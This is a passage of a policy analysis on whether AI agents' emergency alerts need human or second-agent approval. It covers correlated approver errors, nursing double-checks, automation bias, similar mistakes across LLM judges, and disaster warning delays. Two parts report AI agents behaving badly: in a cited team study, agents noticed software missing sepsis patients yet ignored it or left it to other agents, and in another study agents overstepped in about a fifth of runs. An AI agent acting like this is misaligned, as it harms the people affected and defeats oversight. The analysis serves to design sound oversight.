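A small number of alerts that fool both approvers can produce a correlation of 0.3. Out of 10,000 false alerts, each of these approvers passes 100. If 30 of the 10,000 have a faulty map that would fool anybody, both approvers pass those 30 and perhaps one more by coincidence. When p is this small, nearly all of the joint error comes from the shared part, which is roughly r × p. Halving the correlation therefore reduces joint error about as much as training both approvers to make half as many mistakes.

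An error rate of 1% is optimistic. People using the best approval screen approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and rejected 14.2% of legitimate ones. If two approvers did only that well, and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 11% of unsafe requests would get both approvals and about 23% of legitimate ones would be blocked.

Requiring two approvals blocks more real alerts than requiring one, because either approver can hold up an alert by wrongly rejecting it or being absent. If each approver independently rejects 5% of real alerts, together they block 9.75%. If their wrong rejections are correlated at r = 0.3, more of them coincide and the share falls to about 8.3%. A second approver who always agrees with the first blocks no additional alerts, real or false.

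Real alerts probably outnumber false ones by a wide margin, which makes the trade look worse. An office might review 1,000 real alerts and 10 false ones, with approvers who each pass 1% of false alerts and reject 5% of real ones. At r = 0.3, adding a second approver stops an extra 0.07 false alerts on average and blocks an extra 33 real ones. These counts alone don't determine whether a second approver is worthwhile, because staff can fix and resubmit a rejected alert, but nobody can take back a false one. They do suggest reserving the second approval for alerts that would do great harm if they were false.

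### What double-checking achieves in hospitals

No trials have tested second approvers in alert centers. The closest large body of evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to verify a drug before one of them gives it. Researchers distinguish independent checks, in which the second nurse works through the steps without hearing the first nurse's answers, from primed checks, in which the first nurse shares details such as the drug's name.

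*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found only 13 relevant studies, three of good quality. None measured harm to patients. In one of the good studies, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient while the researchers planted two errors. With a single check, 9% caught a wrong dose and 54% caught a wrong drug, compared with 33% and 100% with a double check. These differences are large, but each group handled a different drug, and nurses may be warier of insulin, the drug that needed the double check. A Finnish observational study also linked double-checking to fewer errors, but other studies were too small or relied on nurses to report their own mistakes.

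Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher in Sydney, led two of the most informative recent studies. In the first, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy demanded an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses carried one out for only 36. Nearly all the other checks were primed. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. (The count includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, hence the high rates.)

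This is good evidence that primed checks add little, but there were too few independent checks to tell us much about those. When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. One possible reason is that nurses who asked for an optional check wanted a second opinion.

The second study was a randomized simulation trial with 82 nurses, which did enforce independence. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a commentary that argues for ending mandatory double-checks, emphasizes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure appears to describe individual nurses. As a team, the pairs did better, detecting 77.7% of errors compared with 66.3% for single checks. The benefit depended heavily on experience:

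| Nurses | Errors detected alone | Errors detected by independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two equally careful nurses with independent errors should have missed 11.4%. They missed 22.3%, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.5, even though they checked separately. Correlation cannot explain why less experienced nurses caught fewer errors in pairs than alone, because a pair should catch at least as many as either member would alone. The drop was not statistically significant, but if it is real, these nurses must have checked less carefully in pairs. They did detect noticeably fewer errors as the first checker in a pair than when they checked alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing, and it is one of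 the ways Sagan argued that backups can backfire.

In some settings, dropping the second check seems to do no harm. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a pediatric intensive care unit that ended mandatory independent checks for most drugs. Errors and patient harm did not change. Westbrook puts the sample at 4,417 children over 40 months. A sample that large can reassure a hospital about common errors, but a before-and-after comparison in one unit could easily miss the kind of rare catastrophe that a second approver for public alerts is supposed to prevent.

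Double-checks also seem to fail when the work is urgent. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the error.

How many errors a second approver catches depends heavily on what they are told to check. ECRI, a patient safety organization, cites a simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to catch wrong-patient errors. They caught 15% when the checklist didn't mention the patient's identity and 80% when it did. An alert checklist should therefore have the approver check whether the polygon covers the place named in the hazard report, not just whether the alert is correct.

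Staff can come to treat even a sensible double-checking rule as a formality. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw little point in rechecking a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse led staff to skip or weaken the check. An emergency manager working at 2 a.m. would be especially likely to lack a second approver.

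### Two people watching one automated aid

Nurses mostly check other people's work, whereas someone who approves an AI agent's alert is checking a machine's, and people tend to rely on machines too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

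In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes experiments in which students flew a simplified flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. They missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. Overall, though, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with about 84.

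Skitka then tested whether a second crew member would help. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 1.85 events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made a significant difference to either number.

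Only training about both kinds of error helped. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A manager with this training may therefore question bad drafts more often but still miss a fire that the agent never mentioned.

The experiment gave the second person little chance to help, since the partner was also solving multiplication problems, looked at the same display and could not press the buttons. An approver with a veto and a separate source of evidence might do much better. Professional pilots in a parallel NASA simulation also made these errors in pairs, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison. In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that instructions meant to make pilots feel accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots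 who said they felt accountable, regardless of the instructions, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may just mean that careful pilots feel more responsible.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

An authority could have a second AI agent approve the first one's alerts, so that no one has to be woken. But different models often make the same mistakes, so the second agent may miss the first one's errors.

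*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not measure how often that happens, so it is not a value of r.

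Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, later measured the correlation directly by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation (r) of 0.39. For n judges, the equivalent number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more would hardly help, since the total can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Panels of people judging the same sentences were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, although the comparison favors people because the majority view of human annotators defined the correct answer.

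Newer and better models may be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At that correlation, a second approver would catch fewer than half of the errors the first let through.

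Switching to another company's model may not help. In that study, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. *SynthAVE (2026)*, which used 21 AI judges to check product data, found a clearer benefit, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Even so, the judges together were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

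Hossain, Yousefi and Lim did find one combination with a very low correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download. That looks ideal until one considers how often the small models were wrong, which was about a third of the time. For two approvers with different error rates p and q, the formula becomes pq + r·√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Treating the study's error rates as if they applied to alerts gives a rough comparison:

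| Pair of approvers | Both pass a false alert | At least one blocks a real alert |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models (8% errors each, r = 0.56) | 4.8% | 11% |
| One leading and one small model (8% and 34% errors, r = 0.07) | 3.6% | 38% |

The small model would slightly reduce false alerts but block very many real ones. Low correlation is therefore useful only if the second approver is also competent.

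Every model in these experiments received the same material, so the results measure how similarly models reason from the same evidence. They cannot show how much an authority would gain by giving a second agent different evidence, such as satellite images instead of emergency calls.

### When agents leave safety to one another

Teams of AI agents can also fail in much the same way as the inexperienced nurses. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task, the single agents and the teams built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers set a safety target and a cost target that could not both be met, then measured the share of sepsis cases the software caught.

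Teams of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about five for the two weakest. Single agents usually ran the finished software, noticed that it missed sick patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams more often kept to their own part of the job, and some noticed the harm but ignored it or treated it as another agent's problem. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap.

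Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review one another's work, telling reviewers to focus on safety, and giving the team a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable arrangement gave every agent a written safety specification and made one agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. A safety lead without the specification helped somewhat less consistently.

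The evidence for this explanation is uneven. In a second task, recommending news articles, the Mythos Preview team was only 3 points worse than the single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap between teams and single agents. The study also used only Claude models, which were building software rather than approving a finished product. Still, the finding is a reason not to split the review of an alert among agents that separately check the wording, the polygon and the codes. Each could approve its own part of an evacuation order for the wrong town. One approver should be responsible for the whole alert and have the power to stop it.

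### Four pairings

An authority could use any of four pairs of approvers: two people, an agent and a person, two agents, or an agent and a fixed rule. Nobody has compared the four in an alert center, so the assessments below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Pairing | What the second check can add | How both could fail together | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Local knowledge, and a phone call to the scene | They share a screen, or the second defers to the first | Finding and briefing a second person |
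| Agent and person | Judgment about a situation the agent has misread | The person trusts the agent's draft or summary | Several minutes, if the person checks the sources |
| Two agents | Fast checks at any hour | Similar models misread the same report in the same way | Little time, but more real alerts blocked |
| Agent and fixed rule | Dependable detection of errors that somebody anticipated | The error falls outside the rule | Almost no time, but exceptions need a way around it |

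Two human approvers are the pair most likely to make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older AI models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. These figures are for numerical forecasts, so they can't be used directly in the formula for approvals, but the difference is large. Two people lose this advantage if one simply countersigns the other's work, as most of the nurses in Sydney did.

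An agent and a person complement each other because the agent can read reports quickly and the person can phone someone to check them. But usually the agent drafts an alert and the person approves it. The person therefore sees the agent's answer before forming their own, and automation bias makes that answer hard to reject.

Two agents that run on similar models and read the same reports are the weakest pairing for a high-stakes alert. This is another reason to let a second agent stop an alert but not replace a human approver.

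A fixed rule fails for different reasons than an agent does. Software that compares a tsunami warning's area with the locations of the sirens will fail if its programmer forgot a case, but an urgent-sounding warning or a persuasive phone call won't affect it. Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes mechanical comparison, such as matching a set of drugs to a prescription, from checks that require critical thinking, such as spotting an error in the prescription itself. Rules are well suited to comparing an alert with the selected zones, but someone still has to judge whether those zones are in danger.

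Ordinary code should apply the rule, because a language model may misapply it. *Confidently Wrong (2026)* tested models on written eligibility rules and found that they sometimes failed on chains of exceptions. Their accuracy also changed over a few weeks with no new version announced. A rule in code gives the same result for the same facts until somebody edits it.

A second check of a different kind can help even if the overall measured correlation between errors doesn't fall. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal. The panel's accuracy improved, although its measured number of independent votes did not clearly change. All of the improvement came in close votes, where one judge could change the outcome. When an alert needs two approvals, the second check can change the outcome whenever the first approver says yes.

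### Making the second check independent

The second approver needs separate evidence and a separate view of the alert, and should record a judgment before seeing the first approver's. When callers reported a fire "by the school on Mill Road," the agent guessed that they meant the northern of two schools. A second approver who reads the agent's summary will probably approve that location too. Instead, the software could play them the calls and ask them to mark the location on a blank map or choose "cannot tell" before it shows them the draft. If they mark the southern school or choose "cannot tell," the software would hold the alert until somebody finds out more.

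Separate evidence matters most when the original report may be wrong, because two people who listen to the same hoax call can both believe it even if they decide independently. A separate view, such as a map drawn from the outgoing message, guards against software faults like the one in Los Angeles.

Recording a judgment first prevents priming, but it takes longer than countersigning. In the nursing trial, independent checks added about five minutes to each set of medications. An authority could shorten the task by asking the second approver only about the hazard, the place and the instruction to the public, and leaving the codes and formatting to software.

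Offices can measure whether paired approvers make independent errors. Suppose two approvers separately review 200 flawed drafts during drills, and each passes 20. If their errors were independent, both would pass about two of the same drafts. If both pass the same eight, the correlation between their errors is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. The drafts need to be difficult, because approvers who miss only 1% would make too few errors to estimate the correlation. Each approver should also review some drafts as the only approver, because otherwise the office could not detect the loss of effort that seems to have affected the less experienced nurses.

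## What waiting for approval costs

Delaying a warning for a five-minute check, like those in Westbrook's nursing trial, does little harm when a tsunami is hours away, but an earthquake would be over before the check ended.

ProPublica identified at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which officials in the worst-hit communities sent no IPAWS alerts, or sent them only when people were already caught in deadly floods, fires or mudslides. Although waiting for approval could cause such failures, approval took one minute in the best-documented case, and far more time passed before anyone asked for an alert.

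### Where the time went

Authorization delayed an evacuation alert in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, when wildfires threatened the city in the fall of 2016. ProPublica reports that state and local officials went back and forth for 15 minutes about sending an evacuation order. Power and cell service then failed, and many people in the fire's path could no longer receive the alert. The fires killed more than a dozen people.

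In Paradise, California, the time spent on approval is harder to separate from the time spent on other steps. On November 8, 2018, a utility worker reported a fire about seven miles from the town at about 6:20 a.m., the fire reached Paradise at 7:44, and the county began sending evacuation messages at 7:57 (Graham, 2026). The roughly 97 minutes between the report and the first messages include locating the fire, judging where it would go, deciding what to do and writing the messages. *Paradise Revisited*, Graham's account, does not time these steps separately.

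Faster approval would still have left most people in Paradise, where the fire killed 85, without an alert. The county used CodeRED, an alert service that residents must sign up for, and only about a third had done so. Up to 60% of the alerts to those users failed to connect, so at worst the messages reached roughly one resident in eight. The county also had access to IPAWS, which needs no sign-up, but that failed too. Graham suggests the cause was a mixture of choice, technical trouble and burned cell towers.

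After the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025, Los Angeles County commissioned an outside review. The review found that passing an evacuation decision on to the public took 20 to 30 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). Commanders told a county representative at the command post, who phoned or texted a colleague in the operations center, who entered the area in the software and sent the alert. These steps mostly relay a decision the commanders have already made, so an agent that could read their map might remove much of the relay and still leave the decision to them.

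Authorization caused a different problem in those fires. In its summary of the review, Los Angeles County (2025) acknowledges that its policies conflicted over who had authority to order an evacuation, but it gives no figure for the resulting delay. Wind also grounded the aircraft that would have tracked the Eaton Fire, and an experienced emergency manager was away at a training event. The Associated Press found that orders for some neighborhoods in Altadena came long after houses there had burned. A half-hour relay alone would probably not explain that delay.

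The most detailed record comes from Kerr County, Texas, where flash floods on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people on July 4, 2025. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) reports that the Weather Service sent a flash flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m., 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at the town of Hunt. County officials could have followed it with instructions for particular camps and streets. But the head of emergency management was asleep at a lake house, the emergency coordinator was at home sick, and the sheriff slept until a deputy contacted him at 4:20, as they told lawmakers at a hearing covered by The Texas Tribune (2025).

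At 4:22, a firefighter asked for a CodeRED alert to residents of Hunt. "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor," the dispatcher replied, in a recording that CBS News reviewed. A sergeant approved the request one minute later.

The approved alert was not sent right away. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) quotes testimony that it went out at 5:01. The Texas Tribune later obtained records that list the time as 4:40 and show that the alert reached 1,113 users. KSAT (2025), a local television station, had found no record of any alert before 5:34. Approval took one minute of the total delay, which was 18, 39 or 72 minutes depending on which time is right.

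The sheriff said the dispatchers were overwhelmed. Ligon reports that he testified that a two-person team handled more than 600 calls in the first few hours, while another dispatcher stayed on the phone with two children in a cabin filling with water. If an agent had given the sergeant a finished draft at 4:23, with an approval button that also sent it, most of the later delay would have disappeared, but not the 188 minutes between the Weather Service's warning and the firefighter's request. The Kerr County Lead's *State emergency chief details Kerr County failures* puts the first deaths at about 3:30.

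The Weather Service issued a river flood warning for Kerrville, downstream of Hunt, at 3:33 a.m. It does not send that type of warning to phones, so the first phone alert covering the city came two hours later, at 5:34, about 26 minutes before the river reached flood stage there.

The forecasters handled a missing confirmation well. Between 3:38 and 3:43, they called the county coordinator and the sheriff's office five times, partly to check what the radar showed, but reached nobody. At 4:03 they declared a flash flood emergency without confirmation, based on radar and rain gauges.

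Reluctance can delay an alert more than any of this because officials may never send one. During the 2017 wildfires, officials in Sonoma County, California, sent no alerts to phones through IPAWS because they feared that people outside the evacuation area would receive them and clog the roads. Before Hurricane Helene in 2024, the emergency manager of Yancey County, North Carolina, held back partly because an earlier alert had reached neighboring areas and led to an angry phone call to him. In Kerr County, the coordinator sent no IPAWS alert even after he woke up, because he thought the Weather Service's alerts were enough.

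| Disaster | Time spent on approval | Other causes of delay or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gatlinburg, 2016 | 15 minutes of consultation | Power and cell service failed before the alert went out |
| Paradise, 2018 | Unknown | A fast fire, and a sign-up system that reached few residents |
| Eaton Fire, 2025 | Unknown, but policies conflicted over who could decide | A relay of 20 to 30 minutes, thin staffing, grounded aircraft |
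| Kerr County, 2025 | 1 minute | 188 minutes before anyone requested the alert, then 17 to 71 minutes after approval |

Reviews exist for 11 of the 15 disasters ProPublica examined, and nine of those reviews blamed poor training or planning. Sonoma County later enlarged its emergency office from five employees to 20 and made one of them responsible for alerts. It sent 59 alerts during the 2020 fire season, with people still involved in the decision to send them.

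### Systems that send without a person

Earthquake early warning systems issue alerts without human approval because there is no time for it. ShakeAlert, which the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, relies on the fact that an earthquake's fast, fairly weak waves arrive before its more damaging ones. Sensors near the source pick up the first waves, and software estimates the earthquake's location and size, predicts the shaking in each area, and issues a message if the estimates pass fixed thresholds.

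*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes those thresholds. A WEA message requires an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0 and goes to places where the software predicts light shaking or worse. The MyShake phone app starts at magnitude 4.5 and covers areas of weaker shaking, so its users get more alerts.

People need about 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on after an earthquake warning. Many users receive a message within five seconds of its release, although Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) took from four seconds to tens of seconds in a 2019 test. Even with no approval step, the warning can come too late. In the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019, no place where very strong shaking was recorded could have received a usable warning, even with instant delivery. USGS has since overhauled the warning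 software.

ShakeAlert has produced few false alarms. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that 94 of the 95 events ShakeAlert rated at magnitude 4.5 or above between October 2019 and September 2023 were real earthquakes. *CEEWS*, Marty's presentation on the California system, counts 106 true alerts, 3 false alerts and 8 missed earthquakes up to August 2024. The 3 false alerts were for real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025), which counts differently, reports 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes by late 2023. In both of the last two counts, missed earthquakes outnumber alerts for earthquakes that never happened.

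On December 4, 2025, phones in Nevada and California received an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, but no such earthquake had occurred. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert the system had delivered. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to readings from five seismometers. A single communications fault between Reno and the processing centers caused false readings from three of them, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise.

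The false alert came from an error shared among sensors. Five stations seemed to agree, but three of them effectively supplied only one independent reading. The alert's own log, USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), also shows that none of the reporting stations was within 100 kilometers of the supposed epicenter. Software could treat that as a reason for doubt in a fraction of a second. But a strict rule would block some real alerts, because many of the earthquakes ShakeAlert misses are at the edges of its network, where nearby stations are scarce.

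In a letter published by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2025), members of Congress asked USGS whether it was considering additional verification. A person could not have verified the alert in time, because the log's predicted arrival times for shaking were about 7 seconds after the message in Carson City and about 12 seconds after it in Reno. USGS has said it will improve the automatic safeguards while keeping the system extremely fast.

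A better threshold can also reduce unnecessary alerts without adding delay. In June 2026, more than a million people received alerts for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). Many in the Bay Area barely felt it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that alerts are delivered for shaking rated "weak" or higher. USGS deliberately set the magnitude threshold low in case the software underestimates a large earthquake, but McGuire and colleagues found that USGS could raise it to about 5.5 without hurting performance for large earthquakes.

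Automatic earthquake warnings are spreading. *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026) reports that millions of people got phone warnings in one month as earthquakes struck Japan, California and Venezuela. Venezuela has no national system, but Google's Android alerts, which use phones as sensors, can operate there. Slashdot's *Google Updates Android Earthquake Alerts With 200+ Regions* (2026) reports that the alerts have expanded from 98 regions to more than 200.

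After the Kerr County flood, some Texas lawmakers wanted automatic alerts for rising rivers too. The gauge at Hunt reported every 15 minutes, with a lag of six or seven minutes, so an alert set to trigger at flood stage would have gone out between about 3:06 and 3:22 a.m., at least an hour before the firefighter's request. But there was no gauge upstream of Hunt on the river's south fork, where 27 campers and counselors died at Camp Mystic, so the alert would have given the camp little or no advance notice.

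### When confirmation pays

A simple comparison shows when an alert should wait for someone to confirm it. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, B the benefit of alerting now, D the benefit of alerting after the delay, and C the harm of a false alert. The person confirming alerts catches a share q of false ones and wrongly rejects a share w of real ones.

Sending at once has an expected value of:

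p·B − (1 − p)·C

Confirming first has an expected value of:

p·(1 − w)·D − (1 − p)·(1 − q)·C

Confirmation is better if the second value exceeds the first. Rearranged, the condition is:

(1 − p)·q·C > p·[B − (1 − w)·D]

The left side is the harm that confirmation prevents by stopping false alerts, and the right side is the benefit lost because it delays real alerts and rejects some of them.

As an illustration, suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being real (p = 0.5), and confirmation catches 90% of false alerts (q = 0.9) and rejects 2% of real ones (w = 0.02). Suppose also that a timely alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm (B = 20, C = 1). The left side is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 for every hazard, and only D varies.

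| Hazard | Benefit after delay (D) | Benefit lost (right side) | Confirm first? | Confirming pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant tsunami | 20 | 0.20 | Yes | 69% |
| Flash flood | 18 | 1.18 | No | 28% |
| Earthquake | 0 | 10 | No | 4% |

Only the tsunami alert should wait. The staff who set off Washington's sirens over an Alaskan earthquake were in roughly that position.

### How far the answer depends on the numbers

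The case against waiting for approval is very strong for earthquake alerts. At the 97% precision in Marty's figures, the benefit lost by waiting is about 700 times the harm prevented. Even at 50% precision, waiting would make sense only if a false alert did more harm than a real one did good.

The flash flood result is much less robust and depends most on the length of the delay. If an alert's benefit falls steadily from 20 to zero over the available warning time and the other figures stay the same, confirmation is worthwhile only when it takes less than about 2.6% of that time.

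| Situation | Notice available | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami from Alaska reaching Washington | 3.5 hours | About 5 minutes |
| Flood at Hunt | 106 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| Flood at Kerrville | 26 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Predicted shaking at Carson City | 7 seconds | Under a fifth of a second |

On these assumptions, the one-minute wait for the sergeant's approval in Kerr County would have been justified for an alert sent at 1:14, but the lag that followed would not have been. Assuming a steady decline in an alert's value is probably too pessimistic for the tsunami, because people who need an hour to leave and have several hours before the wave arrives lose almost nothing if the alert comes ten minutes later.

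Doubtful reports justify longer checks. If the chance of a real flood is 10% instead of 50%, the acceptable delay at Hunt rises to about 42 minutes. Somebody therefore has to estimate that chance, and an agent that tends to guess is a poor source for the estimate. An authority could instead use its records of how often each type of report turned out to be true.

Calling back to confirm a report can be worth the delay even when an alert is urgent. Suppose that one phone call reports a missile launch and that such calls are real 1% of the time. Suppose also that a false alert does five times the usual harm (C = 5) and that calling back halves the benefit of a real alert (D = 10). The left side is then about 4.5 and the right side about 0.1, so the office should call back.

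The rule also depends on competent approvers. At the error rates of volunteers using the best screen in Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' experiment (q = 0.758, w = 0.142), the left side falls to 0.38 and the right side for the distant tsunami rises to 1.42, so even the tsunami alert should go out without waiting for approval. Any w above 4.5% is enough to rule out waiting for that alert. This is partly an artifact of the formula, which treats a rejection as final, although an office with hours to spare can reconsider. But an approver who never answers has the same effect as one who says no. With a countdown that sends the alert unless somebody blocks it, like the one in the missile squadrons, the alert would still go out after a delay if nobody answered.

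The formula leaves out some factors that favor waiting. Confirmation may improve the alert, for instance by correcting the polygon, in which case D could be higher than B. C should also include any loss of public trust, which the section "Cancelling and correcting an alert" covers.

An authority can also alert some places immediately and wait before alerting others. ShakeAlert's "Alert Pause" is a compromise between speed near the epicenter and accuracy farther away. A fire alert could follow the same pattern, going to the streets beside the flames immediately and to the next neighborhood after confirmation.

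### Should a person approve every alert?

The argument for always requiring a person to approve alerts starts with Kerr County, where approval took a minute. If staffing, relays and reluctance cause most of the delay, a county can save far more time by preparing drafts in advance and keeping someone awake on duty than by removing the approver. These preparations would also sacrifice little protection.

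ShakeAlert's record is weak evidence about AI agents, because an agent may have to interpret a panicked phone call, and agents overstepped in about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' runs. People can also act sensibly on evidence that no fixed threshold covers. The emergency coordinator in Kendall County, next to Kerr, was up at midnight with what the county judge called an "uneasy feeling." The coordinator stayed in touch with the sheriff's office through the night and opened the operations center at 4 a.m.

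An automatic sender may also make people less careful. Nim Kidd, the head of the Texas Division of Emergency Management, gave lawmakers a similar warning in 2026, saying that counties might stop preparing if the state could take over a failing local response. Kerr County's coordinator had already relied on another sender when he decided the Weather Service's alerts were enough.

Kerr County also supports the case for letting agents send some alerts without approval, because requiring an approver helps only if one can be reached. The Weather Service began calling at 3:38 a.m. but did not reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 and the coordinator until 6:19. An agent that needed a person's approval would have had to wait too.

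The person available to approve an alert may also be unqualified or afraid of being fired. Kidd testified that someone can become a local emergency coordinator in Texas with three hours of training and the signature of a mayor or county judge. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that two bills that would have addressed this failed in 2025. Steven Kuhr, a former head of emergency management for New York State, told ProPublica that colleagues had lost their jobs after warning of disasters that fizzled. Fear of being fired would not delay software that issues alerts at a set threshold, but the officials who set the threshold could still lose their jobs.

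Both sides can accept automatic earthquake alerts, so they mainly disagree about hazards that leave minutes or a few hours to act. The argument for requiring a person's approval is stronger when the evidence needs interpretation and weaker when an instrument measures the hazard directly. It also depends on what the alert tells people to do. If the gauge is wrong, a message telling a few hundred people beside a river to move to higher ground makes them lose an hour's sleep, while an order to evacuate a city puts thousands of cars on the road. Texas could reasonably let a gauge at Hunt trigger the higher-ground message automatically and use the same reading to wake the person who must decide whether to order an evacuation.

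## Limits on which alerts an agent may send

A permission can, for example, let a river gauge trigger a message telling people to move to higher ground but not an evacuation order. In the United States, FEMA already enforces permissions that limit each alerting authority to certain places and types of event. FEMA designed these permissions for human operators, and they leave open most of the questions an AI agent would raise.

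### How an authority gets access to IPAWS

A county that wants to send alerts through IPAWS has to complete four steps, which FEMA describes for applicants:

1. **Training.** Staff take an online course of about two hours.
2. **Software.** The county buys alert origination software that works with IPAWS.
3. **Agreement.** The county signs a memorandum of agreement with FEMA and receives the digital certificate its software needs.
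4. **Permission.** The county applies for the types of alert it wants to send and the area it wants to cover. A designated state official must sign the application, although tribes do not need state approval.

After the third step, the county can exchange messages with other authorities but can't yet alert the public. That would be a sensible level of access for a new agent, which could then share reports with neighboring counties.

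FEMA's *IPAWS Public Alerting Authority Application* (2019) lists 21 event codes, which the applicant ticks separately for phones, broadcasts and the National Weather Service's channels. For example, only states may send child abduction alerts to phones. The applicant gives its area as place codes, usually for one or more counties, while a state agency names the state. The form has no field for limiting how many people an alert may reach, at what hours alerts may be sent, or how often. A county with permission to send evacuation alerts can therefore send one to all its residents at 3 a.m. and another ten minutes later.

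Some codes, such as "Civil Emergency Message" and "Local Area Emergency", could also cover almost anything, and IPAWS checks the code without comparing it with the alert's text. If a county barred its agent from using the evacuation code, the agent could still send a civil emergency message telling everyone to evacuate.

### Rules that assume a person

FEMA's application steps do not mention AI agents. FEMA defines an alert originator as "an individual person at the keyboard/screen," and its *IPAWS Toolkit for Alerting Authorities*, an older guide, requires each new user to take the course and sign rules of behavior. An agent could probably pass the course, but its signature on the rules would be meaningless. These requirements are written for a human operator but do not explicitly forbid an automatic one. USGS already uses IPAWS to send earthquake alerts that no person has approved.

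A county might not have to tell FEMA about its agent. FEMA's *Instructions for Organizations Applying for Access to IPAWS-OPEN* requires applicants to describe each software system that connects to IPAWS, including its purpose and the location of its servers. The county would have to describe an agent with its own connection, but might not have to describe one that works inside software it has already listed.

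According to the toolkit, FEMA could tell which organization had issued an alert but not which user. If that is still true, FEMA would be unable to distinguish an agent from the staff whose certificate it shares, or to revoke the agent's access without also revoking theirs. The toolkit makes the authority's system owner responsible for every alert sent under the authority's identity, presumably including those sent by an agent.

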